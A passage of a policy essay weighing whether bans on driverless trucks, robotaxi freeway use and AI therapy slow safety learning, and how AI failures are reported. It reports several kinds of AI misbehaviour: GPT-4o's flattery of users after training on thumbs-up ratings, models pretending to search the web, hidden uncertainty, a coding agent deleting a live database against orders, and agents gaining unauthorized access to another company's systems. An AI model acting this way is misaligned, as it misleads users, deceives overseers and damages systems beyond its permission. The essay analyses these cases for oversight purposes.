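Waymo's problem with roadworks is a better example of a fault that real use revealed. In June 2026, the company recalled nearly 3,900 cars after at least 13 cases of them driving into freeway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some had driven past ramp closure signs. Waymo responded with a software update and a pause in freeway service, according to Miller's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (2026).

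Waymo later returned to the freeways, and the fault came back. In November the company recalled its cars again after they had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company's filing with the federal government contained no final fix, so the cars are staying off freeways for now. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes another recall, of cars that didn't stay stopped when a police officer signaled them to.

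Waymo's crash record didn't show any of this beforehand. The published comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has driven too little on freeways for a separate comparison. Waymo says the incidents that led to California's restriction caused no collisions or injuries, so a count of injury crashes would have missed them even if it had included freeways. But a car that drives at speed into a lane full of road workers is dangerous even if it hits no one. The record also can't show how the cars would handle heavy snow, because the cities it covers don't get any.

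The recurrence is also evidence against the premise that developers fix the failures they find. Waymo detected the fault, believed it understood the cause and changed the software, but more driving showed that the fix had failed. It is much less clear that this driving had to be done with passengers and without a safety driver, since the company already knew which situation to test.

### California's freeway restriction

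On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" after cars repeatedly entered work zones and one tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. The cars can still drive in cities. The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

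Waymo's city service remains open, so the company can keep learning about pedestrians, intersections and ordinary streets from hundreds of thousands of rides a week. It can also check on city streets whether its cars now obey police hand signals. The restriction removes one setting, where the company had already tried a repair that failed. Lowering the limit in response to evidence is close to what Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend based on their models, which is a limit that is adjusted as evidence comes in.

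But the restriction does reduce what Waymo can learn about freeway driving. It covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its permit for testing without a driver, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo has also suspended freeway rides in other states, where the order doesn't apply, so it can't make up the lost experience in Phoenix or Miami. Any undiscovered freeway fault will probably take longer to find.

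The known fault is different because Waymo can look for it deliberately. The company can reproduce past closures in simulation and build new ones on a private track. The order also appears to allow testing with a safety driver, so Waymo could send supervised cars to real closures. Random freeway driving might include very few closed lanes, but cars sent to find them could encounter several in a night. A developer that knows what to look for therefore doesn't need the huge mileage that random driving would require.

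The rule of three can then help the DMV decide when to lift the restriction. If supervised cars meet 300 closures and never try to enter one, the true rate of attempted entries is probably below 1%. Whether that is low enough depends on how many closures the whole fleet would meet. If it met 1,000 a week, a 1% rate would mean ten entries a week, about as many as led to the November recall. To show that the rate was probably below one a week, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with no attempted entry. The closures would also have to vary in layout, lighting and signs, because passing the same row of cones 3,000 times would reveal little about how the cars handle other closures.

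Even that evidence would cover only the fault Waymo knows about. To find others without exposing everyone at once, the DMV could first reopen freeways to a small part of the fleet. Its rules already allow it to limit how many cars a company runs and where. A tenth of the fleet would take ten times as long to encounter each unknown fault, but the fault would recur a tenth as often while Waymo worked on a repair.

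## Whether bans have slowed learning: driverless trucks and AI therapy

California's Department of Motor Vehicles kept self-driving trucks off the state's roads until April 28, 2026, while Texas and Arizona allowed them. Illinois has barred AI therapists since August 2025, but Utah permits mental health chatbots under certain conditions. Comparing these states is about the closest thing to a test of whether a ban slows safety learning.

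Learning didn't stop in either case. Truck developers learned in Texas instead, and California is now getting trucks developed through years of driving there. The Illinois ban moved some learning to other states and left people in distress to talk mainly to general chatbots, which weren't built for therapy. But both outcomes depended on other states continuing to allow deployment.

### Eight years without trucks

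California's rules for driverless vehicles took effect in April 2018 and excluded vehicles over 10,000 pounds, even from testing, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The state's leaders don't seem to have wanted the exclusion to last. In 2023, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept heavy driverless trucks off the roads (Mishra, 2026).

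Earl Adams, an executive at the truck developer PlusAI, objects to the word "ban" in FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*. He was chief counsel of the federal truck-safety agency in 2021, and says California's officials already knew then that they would have to write rules for trucks, but that writing them took time. The department published a draft in August 2024 and adopted the final version 20 months later.

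Adams may be right about the motive, but a developer couldn't test a truck in California either way. The rule took about five years to change after officials decided to change it.

### What Aurora did in Texas

Aurora Innovation began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. It passed 20,000 driverless miles at the end of June and announced soon afterward that its three trucks had started driving at night (Aurora, 2025). The total reached 100,000 miles by early October, according to Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), and 440,000 by June 2026, according to Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026).

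The trucks could do much less at first than these totals suggest. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports that bad weather limited driverless runs in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025. New software then let the trucks drive in rain, fog and heavy wind, and Aurora extended its routes west to Phoenix. By May 2026 it was preparing them for harder rain and for every kind of roadworks on its highway routes, according to its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). Both letters list new abilities, but neither describes a failure that led to one, so outsiders can't see how Aurora learned to make these improvements.

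Aurora probably learned the most from supervised driving. By the end of January 2026, its trucks had driven more than 4.5 million miles with customers' freight, but only a little over 250,000 driverless miles. Even the driverless trucks had an observer aboard, at the request of one of Aurora's partners. The company designed its second generation of trucks, launched in the summer, to run without an observer (Aurora, 2026).

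Aurora reported no collisions "attributed" to its system in its first 370,000 driverless miles. Unlike Waymo's crash figures, Aurora's count leaves out crashes it blames on somebody else. The distance is also short. By the rule of three, the record is compatible with up to eight attributed collisions per million miles, and it provides almost no evidence about fatal crashes.

Kodiak AI is based in California but couldn't run its trucks there (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). It too went to Texas, where its first driverless trucks hauled sand on private roads in the Permian Basin oilfields. This was a limited pilot, since hardly anyone else uses those roads. At the end of October 2026, Kodiak was still preparing to launch driverless trucks on public highways.

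California's ban on driverless trucks probably slowed learning less than its length suggests. Paxton describes a truck industry full of failed startups in the early 2020s, and those companies failed even though Texas was open to them. Aurora didn't remove its drivers until 2025. California therefore lost about a year of driverless trucking and several years of tests with safety drivers. The loss could be larger if developers would have worked faster with trucks on the roads near their offices, but there is no obvious way to check that.

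Texans bore the risk in the meantime. Drivers between Dallas and Houston shared the highway with Aurora's first driverless trucks, and nobody asked for their individual consent. If the trucks turn out to be safe, Californians will have benefited from the experiment without taking part. They also missed out on any crash prevention the trucks might have provided, though with so few trucks on the road, the number of crashes prevented was surely tiny.

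### How far a mile carries

California's new rules let developers of driverless heavy trucks complete up to four-fifths of their required test miles outside the state. The trucks must complete 500,000 test miles with a safety driver and then 500,000 without one, but California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires only 100,000 miles of each stage to be on California roads. The rest may be driven elsewhere if the developer supplies the reports that California requires.

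The miles count only if the roads and conditions are the same as those the truck will meet in California, or comparable to them. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* defines "same" as identical in such things as road type, lanes, speeds, weather and traffic. "Comparable" means similar enough in the important respects to show that the truck can operate safely in California, which the department decides case by case. The definition of "comparable" matters more, since no road in Texas is identical to one in California.

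A truck fault that appears on average once every million miles, on any highway, has about a 63% chance of appearing during the full million miles of testing. If the fault appears only on California roads, and the developer drives only the required minimum there, the chance falls to about 18%. For a fault that appears once every 100,000 miles, the chances are almost 100% and about 86%. Testing under the rules should therefore reveal most of the common local faults but few of the rare ones.

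Aurora thinks there are few local faults to find, and says its trucks can spread quickly because American interstates are so alike. It has some evidence for this. When it opened a route between Dallas and Laredo, it went from the first supervised runs to approving driverless ones in six weeks. But in 2025, Aurora's trucks had plenty of experience on the road from Dallas to Houston and still couldn't drive it alone in heavy rain. Experience seems to transfer well between highways in similar conditions but poorly to different conditions on the same highway.

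California has conditions that are rare on Aurora's southern routes, such as dense winter fog in the Central Valley and snow on the Sierra Nevada passes. The order requires testing in all the conditions a truck is meant to operate in, but it sets no minimum for each, so a developer could drive 99,000 miles in sunshine and 1,000 in fog. A regulator could better judge whether learning had carried over to California by counting encounters with fog than by counting miles.

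The mileage is a minor obstacle. Some of Aurora's driverless trucks average more than 4,000 miles a week, so ten of them could cover the 100,000 driverless miles in two and a half weeks. The supervised stage would take longer because safety drivers need rest. Aurora may already have all the out-of-state miles it is allowed to count, if the department finds its routes comparable.

The permit rules could also slow changes made after deployment. A developer that wants to amend its deployment permit must test for another 250,000 miles, up to 200,000 of which can be driven elsewhere. Inside Global Tech counts seven kinds of change that require a permit modification, from the level of automation to the days of operation, and warns manufacturers to allow for the delay. Most of the delay probably affects expansion, where it does little harm to learning. But the department says modifications can include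 changes to safety features. If a repair counts as a modification, a developer that has found a fault and written the fix will have to run the truck without it or keep the truck parked while it waits for the amendment. The department recognized a similar problem with testing permits, and removed one item from the list of changes that require a modification because the requirement might have delayed improvements in how trucks deal with emergency crews.

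California has kept part of its old ban on driverless trucks. They still may not carry hazardous materials, bulk liquids or oversized loads, or be used for household moves, and they must mostly keep off streets with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less. While the rule on bulk liquids stands, companies cannot learn on California roads how a driverless tanker handles a sloshing load.

### The first permits and the Teamsters

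By August 2026, Aurora and Kodiak had permits to test in California with safety drivers, and Lockridge reports that Gatik and Plus did too. The Teamsters union, which represents truck drivers, has sued the department to challenge the rules. The union says the department avoided a full economic study by using a procedure meant for changes with costs or benefits under $50 million in the first year. It also says the department claimed that driverless trucks would not eliminate any jobs.

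The lawsuit is partly about safety, but the complaint about jobs concerns a harm that testing miles can't measure. A truck can drive a million miles without a fault and still put drivers out of work. California can't yet learn much about job losses from Texas either, because Aurora expected to have only about 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. An economic study would have to rely on forecasts, so its findings would be uncertain, though the claim of "not one job" is also a forecast and not a very plausible one.

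The department can use data reported under the permits to check whether the ban left California with less reliable trucks. Developers that want credit for miles in other states must report system failures, hard braking and crashes there as well as in California. The department could compare a truck's failure rate in its first 100,000 California miles with its rate in Texas over the same months. If the California rate were much higher and then fell, the difference would be a rough measure of the local learning the ban had postponed. If the rates were about equal, the ban would have had little effect on reliability.

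Even this comparison would have a weakness, because companies choose where to drive. The industry's association names the southern states as a top area for expansion because of their rules, according to Trucking Dive. But Texas also has long, flat, busy freight routes and little snow, and developers might have started there whatever California did. They will presumably start with California's easiest highways too, so early results there could overstate both how well the trucks perform and how well learning from other states transfers to California.

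### Illinois and Utah

The Illinois law on AI therapy took effect in August 2025 and carries fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may still use AI for scheduling and billing. The law also doesn't stop people from discussing their marriage with ChatGPT, as long as nobody sells the conversation as therapy.

Utah had chosen differently a few months earlier. Its House Bill 452, in force since May 2025, lets companies offer mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that the user is talking to a machine. Companies may not sell users' identifiable health information or use what people say to choose which ads they see.

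The law also gives companies a reason to do safety work. A company accused of practicing therapy without a license can defend itself by showing that it followed a written policy filed with the state. The policy requires the company to involve licensed therapists in developing the chatbot and to test, before release and regularly afterward, that it poses no greater risk to a user than a human therapist would.

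This last requirement is ambitious, because few people have measured how often human therapists harm their clients. It also leaves most of the learning inside the company, because a filed policy describes how the company intends to find failures but not how many it found. A regulator in Illinois could read every such policy and still not know whether Utah's chatbots were safe.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax particular rules for a company under a written agreement. One of its first agreements was with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health app for teenagers. A better-known one, announced in January 2026, lets Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor's approval. It excludes drugs with a high risk of abuse, such as opioid painkillers. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and after that the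 system works alone.

Renewing a prescription is a much narrower job than therapy, and a doctor can usually tell whether a renewal was a mistake, so it is well suited to a staged trial. But even if the doctors found no errors in the 250 renewals they reviewed in a class, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three. A dangerous mistake that occurs once in 1,000 renewals would have only a 22% chance of appearing before the reviews stopped.

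When the pilot began, Doctronic cited a comparison in which its system's treatment plans had matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The plans differed in four cases, and who was right in those cases matters more than the percentage. Urgent care is also a different task from renewing prescriptions. Other states would learn far more from the pilot's own error counts, broken down by class of drug and with the reviewers' reasons.

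### Where the conversations went

The Illinois law seems to have immediately affected companies that openly sold therapy. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that some apps had blocked users in states with bans, while others were waiting for the law to become clearer. People in Illinois who downloaded Ash, a mental health chatbot, got a message urging them to write to their legislators. Ash's developer complained that the law had stopped apps like its own but not unregulated chatbots.

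The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but it had a point about learning. Ash's developer could keep learning from users in other states, and developers of general chatbots could keep learning from users everywhere, including Illinois. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. It also worked with clinicians to change how its models replied to these users.

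So developers could still learn from an enormous number of conversations about distress. The ban removed cases in which someone used a model to treat a patient and could follow the result. A company that sees a million worrying messages can find out whether its model's replies were dangerous. It rarely finds out whether the people who sent them were better a month later, because it doesn't know who they were or what was wrong to begin with. A therapist who used the same model with forty clients would know both, and could see whether each client improved.

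The ban also changed who bears the risk. It protects clients who would have trusted an AI because a clinic or an app called it a therapist, but not people who can't get an appointment and turn to a general chatbot. Whether those people are worse off than they would have been with a specialized app depends on how good the apps are, and the ban makes that harder to find out in Illinois.

### Trials with volunteers

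Controlled trials can provide some of the missing knowledge without releasing a product to the general public. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues tested Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. They recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the others went on a waiting list.

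People who used Therabot improved more than those on a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by 51% on average. This comparison can show whether clients got better, which replayed conversations can't. It can't show that Therabot was as good as a human therapist or better than an ordinary chatbot, since some people improve just because someone is paying attention to them.

Staff in the trial read messages after they were sent and stepped in when something went wrong. They did so 15 times because of a safety concern, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. They caught those 13 failures in real use, with consenting patients and a clinician close by.

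The developers had found other faults before any patient was involved. They first trained the model on conversations from the internet, and it reproduced the despair of the people who had written them. They then trained it on transcripts of real therapy, and it repeated therapists' clichés. The team finally wrote its own examples of good practice. None of this work required deployment, and an Illinois university could have done it under the ban.

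The trial itself would probably be illegal in Illinois, even with staff reading every message, because an AI treated the volunteers. This is the clearest case of the law preventing learning while adding little protection, since the participants had agreed to take part and had more supervision than most chatbot users.

Only about a hundred people used Therabot in the trial, so it was unlikely to expose rare failures. Four weeks is also too short to show how talking to a chatbot every night for a year affects someone. Larger trials can look for early signs of long-term effects. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT in different ways for four weeks, and found that those who used it most each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. People chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use.

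Patients, like roads, differ between states. Utah's population, for example, is younger and more religious than that of Illinois. A chatbot that works in Salt Lake City will mostly work in Chicago, but it could give bad advice about whom to call in a crisis or fail to recognize how people there describe one. These differences may be smaller than those between trial volunteers and other patients, since people who sign up for a study and answer its questionnaires are probably easier to help than people who wouldn't.

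### If every state had the same ban

California's truck ban didn't stop developers from learning on public roads, because Texas had no such ban. If every state had copied California's 2018 rules, Aurora could not have run its trucks autonomously on public roads, even with supervision, since the rules also covered testing. Developers would still have had simulation, test tracks and private roads like Kodiak's. They could also have put their sensors and software on trucks with human drivers and run the system in shadow mode, without giving it control. Shadow mode would have taught them a good deal about fog and roadworks, but not how their trucks recover from their own mistakes at 65 miles an hour.

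The money for track tests and simulations might have run out first. Aurora used about $581 million in operating cash in 2025 and took in about $4 million from customers. Investors cover the gap because they expect a market, and Aurora told them that opening California would help bring that market to 60 billion miles a year by 2028. If every state had been closed with no date for reopening, it is hard to see who would have paid for the tests. Developers in other countries might have done the work, but on different highways and with different trucks.

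A universal ban on AI therapy would leave more gaps, because people would still confide in general chatbots. Nevada passed a similar ban in 2025, so many states could plausibly do the same. Developers would keep learning which replies are dangerous, but they would learn very little about which ones help, because trials like Therabot's could not run anywhere in the country. If every state copied the Illinois law but exempted supervised trials, researchers could still find the common failures and measure the benefits. They would most likely not find the rare failures until the bans ended.

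## Whether failure data makes systems safer

When a ban ends, rare failures start to occur, but they make a system safer only if somebody notices them and tells people who then fix the cause. Opponents of restriction mostly take these steps for granted. Developers have traced and repaired some failures quickly, but others stayed hidden or came back after a repair. In one case, a developer's use of customer feedback probably helped cause the failure.

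### The update that flattered people

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal probably rewarded agreement, because people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked good alone had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

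Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it offline by running it on prepared prompts, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results, and the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process, and it released the update based on the positive offline and A/B results.

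OpenAI's GPT‑4o update reached all users on Friday, April 25. The model was flattering people, endorsing their doubts, feeding their anger and urging them to act on impulse, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

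General use exposed the fault quickly. But the A/B test had also given the model to real users, and its small size doesn't explain why it missed such a common fault. OpenAI judged the test by ratings, preferences and patterns of use, all of which flattery can improve. Since the company had also trained the model on ratings, the test and the training shared a bias. A test ten times larger would probably have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence. OpenAI might have caught the problem by asking a few hundred users to describe the model in their own words, or by counting flattering replies.

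The episode also complicates the learning argument. OpenAI did learn from users' ratings, which are deployment data, but it learned how to please people in the moment. A developer can gather more experience and build a less safe system if it measures that experience by approval. An AI therapist that learned from its clients' ratings would be especially prone to this, because a client in despair may give the highest rating to a reply that confirms the despair. A ban on AI therapy would prevent this kind of learning as well as the useful kind.

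OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and let some volunteers try updates early. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. When it released GPT-5 that August, it reported that flattering replies in real use were roughly 70% less common than with the latest GPT-4o. OpenAI made that measurement itself, and the figure doesn't show whether the improvement lasted. Sheahan and Carroll tracked 19 kinds of misbehavior in OpenAI's later models, but flattery wasn't among them. They did track a related fault, encouraging emotional reliance, which became much more common in GPT-5.4.

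### Cruise and Pony.ai

Anyone who used GPT-4o that weekend could see the flattery, but when a driverless car crashes, the best evidence is usually the car's own recording, which the company holds.

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved off and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. According to the California State Assembly, the Department of Motor Vehicles revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging began. Cruise never regained its permit to operate without a driver. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding it, and Cruise announced in February 2025 that its taxi service would not return.

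The car stopped after the collision and then drove on. This was the part of the crash that most needed explaining, and a video that ended early would have hidden it. Cruise's engineers still had the full recording, so any concealment would have hindered the regulator and other developers from learning more than it hindered Cruise. Cruise then lost its permit, which ended the service in which it could have shown that a repair worked. General Motors still uses the technology, but in a system that assists a human driver.

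A single crash in Pony.ai's small test fleet in October 2021 led to a much more complete account of what went wrong. The car hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV quickly took away the company's permit. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, found that the driving system had shut itself down less than 2.5 seconds before the crash. A diagnostic check could mistake a harmless rounding difference in the car's calculations for an error in its location. Pony.ai corrected the code immediately, and NHTSA accepted the repair. The company recalled three cars and filed a recall report that other developers could read.

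Pony.ai and Cruise differed in candor, but Pony.ai had only a damaged traffic sign to explain, while Cruise had an injured person. Companies have the most reason to hide the failures that most need study. California's old rules gave them more reason to do so, because the DMV could respond only by suspending or revoking a permit. Pony.ai lost its permit despite its prompt repair, but regained it by late 2022 on condition that a safety driver was aboard. In 2026 the DMV gained the power to impose smaller penalties, such as limits on a fleet's size or hours, which should give companies less reason to hide failures.

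### What California now collects

Under California's 2018 rules, companies had to report crashes and disengagements to the DMV for cars on a testing permit but not for cars on a deployment permit, although the federal government still collected crash reports. The state therefore collected less data on driverless cars after they entered general use, which is when, according to the learning argument, there is the most to learn from them.

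The DMV also had no count of driverless cars that stopped in traffic and couldn't continue, and knew about them only from the press and social media. In a January 2023 letter, San Francisco's transportation authority said that the reported stops were probably a fraction of the total. Most reports came from late at night, when few people were around to notice, and many who did notice wouldn't think to call 911.

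Since April 2026, companies must report these stalls under both kinds of permit. For each stall, they must report how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars stalled at once. The last item would help the DMV recognize another mass stall like the one during the San Francisco blackout. Companies must also report crashes, system failures and total miles under both permits. Without the mileage, nobody could tell whether a fleet with more stalls was stalling more often per mile or just driving more.

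California requires companies to report hard braking during testing on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles an hour. A report is due when the car slows by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 miles an hour), decelerating at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second. It must include the kind of object the car's software detected. A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag may cause no crash if nobody is close behind, but the same mistake could cause a rear-end collision when someone is. NHTSA investigated Cruise in 2023 after hard braking led to several rear-end collisions, and closed the case after a software recall. California's reporting requirement ends when a company moves from testing to deployment, so the state won't collect these warnings from the largest fleets.

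The new rules also end disengagement reports, which recorded each time the automated system switched off because of a failure or because safety required a person to take over. These reports were a poor way to compare companies, because a company could lower its count by choosing easy roads or telling its test drivers to wait longer before intervening. But their replacement may miss useful information. Companies must now report when a test driver takes over in response to a system failure, which the rules define as a malfunction. If every part works as designed but the driver has to grab the wheel because the car is heading into a closed lane, the company may not have to report it. Waymo's trouble with freeway roadworks seems to have been closer to this kind of error than to a malfunction.

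Police officers can now issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer considered the driving dangerous. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and the Assembly's analysts found it unclear how an officer could check that the notice had arrived. It is odd that California still relies on companies to hand over evidence against themselves after the dispute over Cruise's video.

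### Who sees language models fail

Outsiders can see a stalled car, but AI companies keep most conversations with their models private, so outsiders have to rely on rough substitutes such as WildChat. Outsiders also generally can't read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. When Sheahan and Carroll hid that reasoning from the model that graded the replies, the average error in their forecasts of misconduct rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty, where a model hides its doubts from the user, roughly tripled.

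Companies also miss failures in their own systems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that many of the most serious failures are hard to notice because they look like ordinary work. If the clinic's message sorter wrongly labels an urgent message "routine", that label looks the same as the one on a prescription renewal request.

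Public databases of AI incidents draw mainly on news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), so they mostly contain failures that journalists found newsworthy. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) draws on a wider range of sources, including security advisories and court records, and contains 487 records of failures and weaknesses involving AI agents. In 336 of them, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of those (24%) caused real harm. This percentage is almost useless for judging how dangerous agents are, because it rises to 40% without the ten largest sources and nobody knows how many tasks agents completed safely over the same period.

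The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. It contains 92 failures that no attacker provoked, such as a coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database after people had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. All the InjecAgent cases begin with an attacker, and they cover only three of the twelve kinds of exposed surface in the registry. A developer who relied on those tests would learn nothing about agents that do damage without an attacker. Failure reports can therefore improve tests even when they are too patchy to give a failure rate.

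### What developers must report

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, and the EU's AI Act both require companies to report some failures to the authorities. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as an attempt to generate evidence for later policy. The table compares SB 53's reporting duty, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), with Article 73 of the AI Act, as Sidhu and colleagues summarize it.

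| | SB 53 | AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| What they must report | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by its model | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment |
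| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most other cases |
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | In practice, from December 2027 |

The EU's date is late because Article 73 covers high-risk systems, whose rules the EU has postponed until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. A separate duty covers serious incidents involving the most advanced general-purpose models. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office began enforcing the rules for such models on August 2, 2026. The office will also receive some incident reports on other systems directly, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This should help it recognize when the same fault occurs in several countries.

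Both laws set a high threshold. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. Amendments limited some of the other categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer, but this counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases a catastrophic risk. The GPT-4o update would not have qualified under SB 53, and under the EU's rules it would probably have counted only if someone had shown that the flattery seriously damaged a person's health.

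Mission Local reports that California's emergency office concluded SB 53 didn't require a report even when OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to another company's systems in the summer of 2026, and that the public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the EU's rules did cover the incident but may not cover future ones.

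Reports under SB 53 are also exempt from California's public-records law. From January 2027, the emergency office must publish an anonymized summary each year. Confidentiality may lead companies to disclose more, but other developers will seldom learn what to fix from a summary that combines a handful of incidents. Pony.ai's recall report was more useful to them because it identified the faulty check.

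### Whether reported failures come back

If reporting makes AI safer, a failure should become rarer after someone reports it. The AI Incident Database, one of the main public collections, has a category for later events that resemble an earlier one in their causes and harms. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes this category as a way to capture recurring failures. These records can show that a failure happened again, but not whether it became less frequent, because the database doesn't record how much people used the system, and newspapers may not cover later cases of a failure they first reported on the front page.

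Other collections have similar limits. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies responses to AI incidents using 9,705 news articles, so it covers only responses that reached the press. Kumar and colleagues excluded safeguard performance from their statistics because their sources covered it too poorly. Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether to count a repeated failure as one incident or several, and they warn that collecting reports doesn't by itself reduce risk.

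Individual cases show mixed results. Pony.ai's repair satisfied NHTSA, and flattery seems to have fallen after the GPT-4o update. But Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again after a software fix. Calculator hacking, in which OpenAI's models pretend to search the web, also became more common in GPT-5.4, although OpenAI was already tracking it. These cases aren't a fair sample, because successful repairs attract little attention. But they show that a developer can know about a failure for months and still release a system in which it is more common.

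Companies have the records to settle whether failure data makes systems safer. For each serious fault, a developer could publish the number of failures per million uses before the repair, after it, and after the next model replaced the repaired one. A regulator could require these figures before it lets a company expand. Without them, a legislature that lifts a restriction to promote safety learning can't tell whether the developer has learned anything.

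### Near misses and aviation

Suppose a nurse at the clinic happens to open the "routine" folder before lunch, finds the message about chest pain and calls the patient in time. This is a near miss, an event that could easily have caused harm but didn't. It reveals the same fault as the case in which the patient went to the hospital, but without harming the patient. Neither SB 53 nor Article 73 would require anyone to report it, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

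Aviation has had such systems for decades. In the United States, NASA collects confidential safety reports for the aviation regulator, and some reporting schemes offer limited immunity from penalties, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). European law combines mandatory and voluntary reports, removes identifying details and protects people who file reports from punishment. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests a similar approach for Article 73. *Beyond Training* (2026) emphasizes that aviation also separates airlines, regulators and accident investigators. It warns that without this separation, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicize them. Cruise, by contrast, had to show its video to the department that controlled its permit.

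As Kumar and colleagues point out, NASA says its reports can't be used to estimate how often something happens or whether it is becoming more common, because reporting is voluntary. A near-miss system for AI would have the same weakness. Developers could learn from it that a fault exists, but they would need usage records to find out how common the fault is and whether a repair worked.

Pilots also have an unusually strong reason to report, since they will be aboard if the same thing happens again. Software engineers aren't exposed like this to a chatbot's next mistake. Nurses, test drivers and therapists are closer to the danger, and many of them don't work for the developer, so an AI scheme could take reports directly from them, though it would have to protect patients' privacy. *Beyond Predictable Paths* proposes replacing written accounts with categories broad enough that each contains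 many reports, but this would remove some of the detail engineers need. The clinic's developer could fix the fault only after learning that the symptom came last in the message, a detail that a category such as "missed urgent case" would omit.

Immunity should cover honest mistakes but not false evidence, or a company could edit a crash video without being punished. This protection for people who report seems compatible with strict limits on deployment. A rule that requires a human to approve an AI system's decisions constantly produces near misses, because every justified correction is one. Colorado already requires health insurers to keep audit logs of their AI systems. If the state collected the corrections in those logs and shared the faults they revealed, developers might learn more there than in a state that allowed unrestricted use and collected nothing.
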